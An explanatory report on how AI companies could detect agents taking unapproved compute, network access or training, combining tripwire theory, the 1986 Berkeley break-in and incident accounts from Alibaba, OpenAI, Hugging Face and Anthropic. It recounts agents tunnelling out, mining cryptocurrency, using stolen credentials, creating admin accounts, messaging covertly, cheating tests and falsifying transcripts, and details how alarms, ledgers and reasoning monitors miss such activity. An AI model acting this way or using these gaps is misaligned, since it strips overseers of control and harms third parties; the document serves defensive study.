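# Detecting unsanctioned capability expansion by AI systems: compute accounting, network monitoring and decoys

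## What counts as unsanctioned capability expansion, and what is a tripwire for it?

Unsanctioned capability expansion means that an AI system gains computing power, training, access or outside resources that nobody with authority approved. This is now a practical concern because AI companies run agents (AI models that can write and execute code and operate other software) inside their own networks, close to the machines on which they train new models. Such an agent might be able to make itself more capable without permission. The alarms meant to catch this are called tripwires, and most of them come from older methods in bookkeeping, network security and the use of decoys. A 1986 computer break-in, which involved no AI, shows how these methods work together.

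### The Berkeley break-in

In August 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer working on the computers of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, investigated an error in the accounts for computer use. The Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*, reported that the gap was 75 cents, and Stoll told the paper that a gap of $1,000 would not have caught his interest. Stoll (1988), in *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, explains that the laboratory's accounting program could not balance its books because someone had created an account with no billing address. Staff deleted the account, but the problems continued, and they soon noticed someone with a system manager's powers trying to alter the accounting records.

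The laboratory decided to let the intruder in and watch. Staff attached printers and recorders to the incoming lines and within days had a record of every keystroke. They kept this equipment outside the computer because a monitoring program on the machine would have warned the intruder, while even a system manager could not detect a printer on the line. A simple alarm monitored the lines for the names of stolen accounts and dialled an operator's pager when one appeared. Because the intruder searched the laboratory's electronic mail for signs that he had been discovered, staff discussed the case by telephone and planted a few false messages to reassure him.

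Finding him was harder, since he seldom stayed connected for more than a few minutes. The trail led to a defence contractor's modems in Virginia and later to Germany, where it could be narrowed only to a city. So Stoll's group wrote fake memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, and put alarms on the files. The intruder read them for more than an hour (two hours, according to the newspaper), while telephone technicians completed the trace to Hanover. Staff could have learned from the billing records alone only that something was wrong. They learned what the intruder was doing from the line recordings, and they needed the fake memos to locate him.

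The alarms worked less well in this case than it first appears. The contractor's telephone records showed that the attacks had begun many months before Berkeley noticed anything. The intruder switched off accounting wherever he could, as he did at the University of Bremen. He also seemed to prefer taking over existing, unused accounts to creating new ones, a method that would have avoided the billing error that gave him away. When staff tried to match different sets of records, they found that the system clocks had drifted by minutes and the network log's clock by several hours.

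### Routes to more capability

Training produces a model by running a program over large amounts of data and adjusting a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on an existing model. Inference is using a finished model to produce answers, which doesn't change the weights. Training and inference both use time on specialised chips, often the same ones.

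An AI system can expand its capabilities without permission by taking more computing time. With more chips, an agent can run more copies of itself or work longer on a problem, even though its weights stay the same. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's plan for guarding against its own agents, lists this as one way an AI differs from a dishonest employee. It argues that a company has much more reason to guard against misuse of its own chips when the attacker is an AI, because an AI may grow more powerful by acquiring compute. The evaluation group METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. That judgement rests on a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta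 and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Hidden training means training or fine-tuning a model without the knowledge of those entitled to know. An agent that borrows chips loses the extra compute when it returns them, but if it uses them to fine-tune a model, it leaves behind new weights that anyone with access can run later.

The remaining route is to acquire resources or create copies outside the environment in which the operator allows the system to work. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) states that a rogue frontier system would have to copy its weights out or recreate them, and then find hardware able to run them. According to the paper, both barriers are likely to weaken as smaller open models improve, and frontier agents have already attempted such copying in controlled evaluations. *Signals in the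 Noise* (2026), a study of how far public sources could reveal a loss of control over AI, puts the dividing line at the moment a system starts to acquire outside computing power, network access or financial instruments. From then on, according to the study, the system leaves traces that people other than its operator might find, though these are hard to tell from legitimate automated traffic.

Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists escape and a lasting rogue deployment inside the company as separate pathways. This is the right division for detection, because a system that stays inside need never send anything out, so even a perfect record of outbound traffic could miss it. A system that has escaped no longer appears in the company's compute accounts.

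### Cases that strain the definition

If an operator grants an agent a thousand hours of chip time and the agent uses all of them on its assigned task, this is not unsanctioned expansion, because someone with authority approved the hours. An alarm triggered only by high usage would be a false alarm. The case is less clear when a company grants quotas by default and a thousand agents use their full quotas in the same week. Each agent had permission, but nobody considered the total. It seems better to call this a failure by the people who granted the quotas than an expansion by the agents, unless the agents got the quotas by misdescribing what they were for.

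An agent that starts an approved job and then uses it for something else counts as unsanctioned expansion, because approval covers a job's purpose as well as its hours. Phuong and colleagues describe a hypothetical job that passes for a routine experiment while it runs an agent that nobody monitors. Compute accounting, which matches the computing time that chips delivered against the jobs, people and agents approved to use it, would miss this. Accountants look for an unexplained residual, meaning time used that they cannot match to any approved job, and here the residual is zero because every hour matches. To detect the misuse, someone would have to check what the chips were doing.

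In the hardest case, agents write down what they learn in a shared store and later agents read it, so the group gets better at its work without additional chips or training. Phuong and colleagues include this in their list too. They say AI attackers may gain power through better coordination, for instance by establishing a long-term memory, and defenders can limit how much agents communicate and how long their notes persist. The improvement is sanctioned if the operator set up the store for this purpose. But if the agents made their own store in a place nobody intended, or use the notes to share passwords, they have gained access without approval.

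Permitted notes could add up to an ability that the operator would have refused if asked, and the definition does not cover this case. A computing ledger, power meter or traffic log would not reveal the ability either, so the operator would have to test what the agents can do.

### Alarms and barriers

Here, a tripwire is a measurement or trap that raises an alarm when a system does something it was not permitted to do. Preventing the action takes a barrier, such as a password, a spending cap or a firewall that refuses a connection. The same equipment often does both jobs, as when a firewall refuses a connection and records the attempt, but the two jobs can conflict. Berkeley kept its barriers down so that its alarms could gather evidence, with an operator ready to cut the line if the intruder began deleting files. Stoll argued that shutting him out at once would have left the laboratory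 unable to watch him but would not have kept him off the wider network.

For AI, the idea of a tripwire goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks how developers could control a machine much more intelligent than they are. Bostrom's tripwire runs diagnostic tests on the system, possibly without its knowledge, and shuts it down if there are signs of danger. It is one of several methods he describes for limiting what an AI can do. Another is "boxing", which seals the system off physically or restricts the information that passes in and out.

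John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies sorts these tests by what they monitor. Behavioural tripwires detect a boxed AI's attempts to break out, for example by radio. Ability tripwires test the AI regularly and shut it down if a skill improves too fast or nears a dangerous level. Content tripwires monitor its internal processing for suspicious changes, such as in how it represents its final goals. Bostrom also suggested watching the AI's use of resources for unexpected patterns, which is close to compute accounting. He also proposed installing a fake network port to see whether an AI that should have no wish to reach the internet would try to use it. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the book, describes such honeypots as a way to lure an undesirable AI into revealing itself.

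Bostrom treats the shutdown as part of the tripwire. Separating the alarm from the response makes it possible to assess each one, which is useful because, as Bostrom warns, even a tripwire that works perfectly adds no safety if managers simply restart the system after an alarm. Danaher likewise notes that impatient developers might throw away the benefit. More fundamentally, Bostrom worries that a superintelligent system might find a way around any tripwire people could devise, so the book recommends tripwires mainly as an aid during development. Experiments can investigate how far that concern applies to systems well short of superintelligence.

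"Tripwire" has a second meaning in AI policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) discusses tripwires in "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises to take certain precautions once a model reaches a stated capability. This meaning is closer to Bostrom's ability tests. A model can reach the stated capability through training that everyone approved, without anyone breaking a rule.

Two rates describe how good an alarm is. The detection rate is the share of violations that trigger it. If testers stage 100 violations and the alarm sounds for 90, the rate is 90 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted activity that triggers it. Making an alarm more sensitive usually raises both rates. Because permitted activity is much more common than violations, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

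Outside staged tests, the detection rate is hard to know because nobody counts missed violations. Berkeley's recordings are a rare exception, because they captured the attempts from the attacker's side. The intruder tried about 450 computers, and according to Stoll only five sites, or 1 to 2 percent, got in touch after noticing an attempted break-in. Others may have noticed without saying so, so the figure measures how often a targeted site noticed and reported an attempt, which is perhaps more useful to know.

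### Who is hiding, and from whom

Much of the evidence about these alarms comes from contests where the opponent was not an AI. One such opponent, a thief who controls a server, is modeled on Stoll's intruder. He could change anything on that machine, including its records, but nothing on the printer beside it. Similarly, an AI agent cannot falsify a meter it cannot reach.

Other results from hunting thieves apply less well to AI systems. A thief arrives from outside and has to explore, which sets off alarms. Phuong and colleagues point out that an AI trained on a company's internal code or documents has less need to look around, so it leaves fewer traces, and honeypots become less useful or need adapting. They put the share of human employees who are insider threats at under 0.1 percent, whereas a fault in one model could affect nearly every agent a company runs. Those agents could divide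 an improper act into steps that each look harmless. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that agents combine an insider's broad access with the scale of an outside attack. Fear of dismissal or prosecution, which restrains some human insiders, may not restrain agents at all.

A second body of work deals with operators who hide training from an inspector. The inspector, who might act for a government or under a treaty, checks whether a data centre is training models beyond an agreed limit. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists what an inspection regime might use: limits on training compute, criteria for which data centres need oversight, monitoring features built into chips, software that analyses running code, and chips that can perform inference but cannot train efficiently. The operator owns the building, the wiring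 and the machines, and can prepare for a visit. An AI agent owns none of these, so a measurement that works against a dishonest operator should also work against an agent.

But the inspector and an AI company are looking for different things. Limits on training compute are aimed at large runs, and an agent that fine-tunes a small model on a few chips could stay far below them. The inspector may also learn much of what they need by establishing that training is happening at all, while an AI company trains models all day and has to find the one run that nobody approved. A method that recognises training 99 times in 100 could still be no help in telling that run from the approved ones.

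The main concern here is an AI system that hides from its own operator. The operator has some advantages that neither Stoll nor an inspector had, since it can read much of an agent's reasoning, reset the agent's memory and replay an incident to see what happened. But *AI Security Priorities* warns that an agent able to run code and reach internal tools could compromise the infrastructure that hosts it. Stoll's intruder had to break in before he could reach the accounting program, while an agent might have the job of maintaining such a program.

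How much these differences matter depends on the alarm. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists "a rogue human or AI" as a possible source of an unauthorised copy of a model's weights. The distinction hardly matters for an alarm on outbound traffic, because either one has to send the same quantity of data through the same connections. It matters more for a decoy, which works only if the intruder believes it is real. The fact that human intruders have fallen for decoys is weak evidence about an AI system that may have read the company's documentation and perhaps Stoll's article.

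## Which alarms have caught AI systems taking resources, and how quickly?

Since 2025 AI companies have published several accounts of agents that took computing time, network access or passwords without permission. These are better evidence about tripwires than stories of human thieves, though there are few of them and most are companies' reports about themselves. When an alarm did fire, it came from ordinary security equipment such as firewalls and network monitors. How quickly an alarm works depends on whether one measures the time to the alert or to a later step, because staff must still find out that an AI agent caused the alert, judge how serious it is and stop the agent.

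### Firewall alerts at Alibaba

ROME is an open-source agent that a team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, built mainly for programming. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. During these attempts, ROME ran code in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that an agent is not supposed to leave. The software that managed the sandboxes was also meant to restrict their outbound traffic, or egress.

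*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on the model, reports that the first sign of trouble came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to probe the company's internal network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing large amounts of calculation.

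The team first suspected a conventional security problem, either a badly configured outbound filter or an intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. Staff then compared the firewall's timestamps with their own system readings and training records. The odd traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code, and the model's logs for those episodes contained the steps that had led to it. The agent had opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the checks on incoming connections. It had also mined cryptocurrency on chips assigned to training. No task prompt had asked for the tunnel or the mining, and the tasks could be done without them.

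The matching timestamps would prove little on their own. Alibaba's sandbox system can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so during a busy run some agent would probably be executing code whenever an alert fired. The logs are much better evidence, because they connect particular actions to particular traffic. However, the team's description of the episode quotes none of them and gives no dates, durations or amounts. It also does not identify the machine at the far end of the tunnel or the owner of the account that would have received the coins. An agent could also have started the traffic without choosing to mine, by installing a software package containing a hidden miner. The team says the agent "proactively" initiated the steps, which suggests otherwise, but readers cannot check this claim.

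The team considered more ordinary explanations first and dropped them only when they didn't fit, and the finding was embarrassing to publish, so the agent's own actions probably caused the traffic. It is much less clear why the agent took them. The paper calls the mining and the tunnel "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" normally describes a means to a further end, and the team does not show what end the coins would have served. The paper does not report that the agent wanted money or wanted to get free; some retellings add those motives.

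The paper gives no dates, so nobody outside Alibaba can say how long the team took to find the correct explanation, only that the violations recurred over multiple runs before then. According to the paper, mining diverted chips from training and raised costs, but the costs did not reveal it. The firewall caught the mining because miners have to communicate with machines outside the company, which a hidden internal job would not have needed to do.

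### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

A much better documented case ran from May to July 2026. Agents in OpenAI's research environment reached the internet without permission, and some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server, which they misused to leave each other messages and to get online.

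OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, attributes the behaviour to cheating. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Whatever their aim, the agents acquired internet access, administrator rights and other people's machines without approval. They also shared work between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate.

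The table lists the main signals and the number of days between each one and the July 19 alert, which finally led OpenAI to stop the runs.

| Date (2026) | Signal | What followed | Days to July 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages, and instances of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July 5 incident still did not know of the message board | 54 |
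| June 27 | A security tool detected a port sweep | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and let the run continue | 22 |
| July 5 | A monitor reported that the package server was down | Staff found an unauthorised administrator account and rebuilt the server | 14 |
| July 8 | Agents got back online, with no alert that OpenAI reports | Agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13 | 11 |
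| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected | 3 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual requests involving login identities | OpenAI began to stop the runs the same day | 0 |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files | The two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident | |

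The late May sighting is the vaguest entry because OpenAI does not name the team or give an exact date. It places the sighting "around the same time" as May 26, when agents first used the package server to reach outside machines. People made this sighting, apparently without an alarm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post accompanying the technical report, acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

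The June 27 alert was triggered by a port sweep, which tries connections on many machines to learn which ones answer. Agents had gained administrator control of the package server on the evening of June 26, little more than a day before the alert. Responders correctly linked the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into the network. On-call staff nevertheless advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI does not explain this advice. Staff may have mistaken the sweep for permitted activity slightly out of bounds, since scanning a network is roughly what one expects from agents taking a hacking test. The agents kept their administrator account for eight more days.

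The intrusion came to light because agents had used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. The next day's alert concerned the outage. As with the 75-cent discrepancy at Berkeley, a fault in a routine service exposed an intrusion that the security tools had not fully revealed. Agents that used the server less might have kept the account for longer. This time responders found the account and other unauthorised changes. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the machine and reported the flaw to its developer. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

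The repair addressed the flaw but not the agents' behavior. By then, at least two groups at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages, the team in late May and the responders in June. But the leaders of the July response did not know that the message board existed or see why it mattered. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. By 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours later, agents were using it to reach the internet again.

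OpenAI reports no alert for the next eleven days. At least one event could have triggered one: on July 9, its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet before the agent found another way out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Activity wound down after many of the runs ended on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish. The attack had therefore largely ended a week before OpenAI's alarm went off.

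### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face was faster, taking at most five days to detect an intrusion. Agents first executed commands on its servers on Saturday, July 11. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated the following Thursday, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security readings. The company credits the detection to the correlation of several readings, none of which revealed the intrusion on its own.

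Staff ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed a timeline in hours, which would usually have taken days. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack data, so they switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. They identified the attacker as an autonomous agent system that had carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes.

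Hugging Face could not tell whose model was behind the attack. Its disclosure says the model could have been either a hosted one with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight one. It assumes that an attacker had set the model to work, and doesn't consider that a company's own test might have escaped its control. Hugging Face reports that it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

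On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By then, OpenAI had records of its own agents going online without permission and a public description of unidentified agents attacking Hugging Face, which its test agents had reason to visit, but nobody seems to have connected the two.

### July 19 and 20

A monitoring tool raised the July 19 alert at 12:03 UTC, after detecting unusual requests involving the package server's login identities. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. Much of the damage inside OpenAI happened during that time. Agents took control of the machine underneath the package server and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI does not report that agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. Stoll's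 group avoided the risk of such interference by keeping its recorders off the computer they monitored.

In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI does not say how many of these existed before the alert, so the count is only a rough indication of how much had gone unnoticed.

At that point OpenAI still had no reason to connect the incident to Hugging Face. Responders then found Hugging Face passwords among the files that agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging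 Face for help.

### Which delay to count

The longest figure, 54 days, is the time between the first known use of the package server to reach the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to act. A team noticed such access at about the start of that period, so the figure reflects how long the company took to act more than how quickly its alarms worked. Counting from April 20, when OpenAI now says an agent first wrote a stray file to the server, would make it 90 days.

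The 22-day delay after June 27 resulted from a single judgement, but stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in. Agents in other training runs had used the same server in the same way, and the model that led the attack had trained while the message board was available. A fuller investigation in June would probably have helped more than stopping the run alone.

The 11 days from July 8 to the July 19 alert look like the fairest test of the alarms, because OpenAI had just rebuilt the server and closed the route it knew about. But even this figure makes the alarms look better than they were. According to OpenAI's report, agents set off the July 19 alert by attacking the company's own infrastructure, and this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after July 13, that alert would not have fired, and the company might have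 learned of its involvement only when Hugging Face traced the server's name.

OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that examine a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many training runs and on most internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It says that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and about nine days before the real alert. This is believable because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, once it had used the investigation to improve its methods for finding this behaviour. Also, people had received a correct alert on June 27 and let the run continue.

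Almost everything known about OpenAI's alarms comes from OpenAI, which has added to its account over time. In its first statement, published on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" and mentioned no earlier alert. Willison's timeline, compiled from a talk that OpenAI gave in early August, includes the July outage but neither the port sweep nor the sighting in May. Those appeared in OpenAI's report of August 26. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but they examined the agents' behaviour rather than the company's own investigation, and they did not check the claims in its report. The account of July 20 is better supported, since it rests on a match between two companies' records and OpenAI had little to gain from inventing it.

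The agents had also tried to falsify their own transcripts. METR found successful, small-scale falsification in parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two examined different data, which may explain the difference. Both thought the falsification was aimed at the test's automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. An investigator who identifies an agent from its logs, as the ROME team did, needs some assurance that the agent could not edit those logs.

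### An email from Claude Mythos Preview

In another well-known case, the agent reported itself because its instructions told it to. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and behaviour, describes a test of an earlier version. A simulated user told the model to escape from its sandbox, which could connect to only a few approved services, and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access, and the researcher found out when it sent an unexpected email.

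This shows that the model could get out, but it is weak evidence about detection. Anthropic mentions no network alert, and the model had been told to send the email. A model without that instruction might have produced no signal at all. The escape was also permitted, but nobody had asked the model to then post details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic does not say how or when staff discovered the posts. The sandbox was separate from the system that held the model's weights, and the model did not show that it could reach the weights or any other internal system.

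The same document reports that Mythos Preview also tried to get around network restrictions during training, without being asked. It tried in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000. It did so to download data that made its tasks easier, using the technique that later appeared in the requested escape. Because a large training run contains many episodes, even this rate could mean a considerable number of unapproved internet connections. Anthropic describes finding them by reading transcripts, not through a network alarm. An older model summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and marked anything surprising, and researchers then reviewed the results.

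Anthropic held the model back from general internal use for 24 hours while staff examined it for signs of misalignment. The company says the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, when employees were using the model under monitoring.

### Cases that no alarm caught

At Alibaba and OpenAI, the alarms fired well before anyone responded correctly, and staff spent most of the delay working out what the alarms meant. Alibaba's staff suspected a human intruder or a faulty setting. OpenAI's on-call staff had the right suspect in June but misjudged how much the activity mattered. Hugging Face recognised an AI agent but looked for an attacker behind it. Investigators found the explanations by comparing separate records, such as firewall times with training logs, or the passwords OpenAI had found with those Hugging Face had replaced. No computing ledger or decoy contributed to any of these discoveries,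 although OpenAI has since said it is adding decoys.

These cases were all eventually noticed, so they cannot show how often incidents go unnoticed. Anthropic found earlier incidents of its own in the summer of 2026, when it searched the transcripts of about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

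In these tests, Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open, so the models did not break out. They did, however, take things that nobody had given them. According to Anthropic's later assessment, one of them, Claude Mythos 5, tried to use other people's payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. The runs involved lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a live alarm to have made a difference.

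The first search also missed an incident because the AI agent that gathered the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling material for METR, about seven months after the incident occurred in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

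That result is reassuring up to a point. Anthropic also tested new monitors that examine a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which the company considers the most worrying. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. A large search using a similar method could have the same weakness, although this one did find the incident again.

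There are many more incidents than these. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, including defying users' wishes, escaping from tests and fabricating results. Companies have seldom published enough about an incident to show which alarm fired and when. Anthropic could at least review what its agents had done, because they had been working in tests that kept transcripts. An agent running on chips that nobody knew it had might leave no transcript, in which case the evidence would have to come from the chips.

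## Can a ledger of computing time reveal use that nobody approved?

An agent may work without leaving a transcript, but it cannot work without chips, and a company knows how many chips it has. Compute accounting starts from that number. Staff multiply the number of chips by the hours in a day, which gives the chip-hours available, and then subtract everything they can explain:

unexplained residual = chip-hours available − faults − idle time − approved jobs

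Someone then has to find out what the chips were doing in the hours that remain.

Much of the thinking behind this method comes from research on treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an inspector who estimates how much computing an operator did in total and how much of it the declared jobs account for. If they account for nearly all of it, there was no room for a large undeclared job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a developer who wants to prove that it never trained a model above a certain size. The developer cannot show a run that did not happen, but it can show that its verified jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres. (The phrase "compute accounting" has another meaning in law. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use it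 for counting the computing behind one model, to decide whether the model crosses a legal threshold.)

Idle time is the easiest part to get wrong. If staff call an hour idle whenever they cannot match it to a job, the residual is always zero and hidden use is recorded as idle time. They have to measure idleness from the chips themselves, which requires a cut-off. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) proposes taking a reading every minute and counting a machine as idle if its chips stay below 5 percent use for half an hour. That is sensible for finding waste but rather loose for detecting hidden use. If 1,000 chips ran just under 5 percent all day, they would do the equivalent of about 1,200 chip-hours of work that the ledger would not show.

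Faults are routine in large clusters. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. Most cause little downtime. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, estimated that a machine ran for 67 hours between failures and took 0.3 hours to restore, so it was available 99.5 percent of the time.

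A crash can also force a job to repeat work. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found that hardware failures affected under 1 percent of jobs on Meta's research clusters, but those jobs accounted for 19 percent of chip time. A ledger in chip-hours needs no correction for repeated work, because the extra hours still belong to the approved job, but a ledger in mathematical operations does need one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run as 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5×10^25, because they recalculated some results to save memory. A third of the real total would then look unexplained. An AI company can avoid this problem by counting hours, at least for its own chips.

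### How large would a hidden run have to be?

Consider a cluster of 10,000 chips, which provides 240,000 chip-hours a day. A residual of 1 percent is 2,400 chip-hours, as if 100 chips were running around the clock for nobody. Suppose that each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second. This is 40 percent of the speed that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes for an H100 running flat out. The residual then amounts to

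2,400 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10^14 ≈ 3.5×10^21 operations a day.

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.1×10^23 operations, according to Shavit's paper. A run of that size would take about 90 days if it stayed within the residual.

Fine-tuning takes far less computing time. Training needs roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens would therefore take 4.2×10^20 operations, or about 290 chip-hours. A hundred chips could finish in about three hours.

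| Use of the 10,000-chip cluster | Chip-hours | Share of one day's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model on one eight-chip machine for a day | 192 | 0.08% |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens | 290 | 0.12% |
| A day's downtime at 99.5 percent availability | 1,200 | 0.5% |
| A residual of 1 percent for a day | 2,400 | 1% |
| Training GPT-3 | 218,000 | 91% |

So the ledger reveals large runs much better than small ones. The fine-tuning run uses a quarter of the computing time the cluster loses to ordinary faults in a day. A minimal rogue deployment of a few agents sharing one machine would use even less.

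The residual's daily variation matters more than its average. Suppose harmless bookkeeping errors leave 2,400 chip-hours unexplained on a typical day, usually give or take about 480. A hidden run that took another 2,400 a day would double the residual, and staff should notice at once. A single fine-tuning run of 290 would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. But if an agent took 290 chip-hours every day, staff could find it by averaging. Over 30 days random errors partly cancel, and the average would typically be off by 480/√30, or about 88 chip-hours, so a lasting rise of 290 would stand out. Real errors cancel less than this because faults come in clusters. And if the hidden use began before staff measured the normal residual, they would have included it in that baseline.

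GPT-3 is also an old point of comparison. Shavit notes that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, so the same 1 percent can train a more capable model each year. A company that has tolerated a stable residual for several years should probably tolerate a smaller one now.

### Records to check against each other

AI companies probably have most of the necessary records already. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI research has been automated, expects frontier companies to track computing "meticulously" to control costs and plan purchases. It recommends recording how much goes to training, experiments, internal agents and outside customers, and expects sorting uses into these categories to be the main difficulty. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that many large companies log computing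 by project, but it found no common standard, in some cases not even between divisions of one company. Some of a residual may therefore come from two departments that label their jobs differently.

The main record is the log of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. The log lists who requested which chips and when each job started and stopped. Staff can compare it with readings from the chips, the list of approved projects and quotas, and the bills if the company rents machines.

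| Records compared | Mismatch to investigate | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chip readings and scheduler log | A chip is busy but has no job | A crashed job left a program running |
| Scheduler log and approved projects | A job has no project or no current owner | Someone forgot a label, or left the company |
| Scheduler log and provider's bill | The bill includes machines that the scheduler does not list | Another team rented them |
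| Quotas and requests for quotas | A quota rose without a request | An administrator made an informal change |

Collecting the readings takes little computing power. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored 319 chips on a research cluster at Princeton University. Their program read each chip ten times a second and the scheduler about once an hour, and used less than 1 percent of one processor core on a four-chip machine. They also found that a standard Nvidia tool can badly overstate use, reporting 100 percent when only one of an A100 chip's 108 processing units is working.

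### Keeping the records out of an agent's reach

None of these comparisons works if an agent can edit both records, because it can make them match. Stoll's intruder switched off accounting wherever he could, and agents in OpenAI's tests tried to falsify their own transcripts. If an agent deletes its job from the scheduler log but cannot change the chip readings, the deletion creates a mismatch, because the chip is busy with no job listed.

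The Princeton program stored each machine's readings in a database on that machine. This protected the study from crashes elsewhere, but anyone who took over the machine could have altered its past readings. If the readings are used to trigger an alarm, they should be sent promptly to a separate system where entries can be added but not changed. The monitored agents should not have passwords for that system or help maintain it.

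*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, assesses how easily customers could alter different records. Names and addresses are fairly easy to fake, but billing records of the hours and machines used are "highly difficult or impossible" for a customer to change. Customers cannot easily edit the provider's readings of power or chip activity either, but they might make the readings misleading by altering the work, which would probably slow it down.

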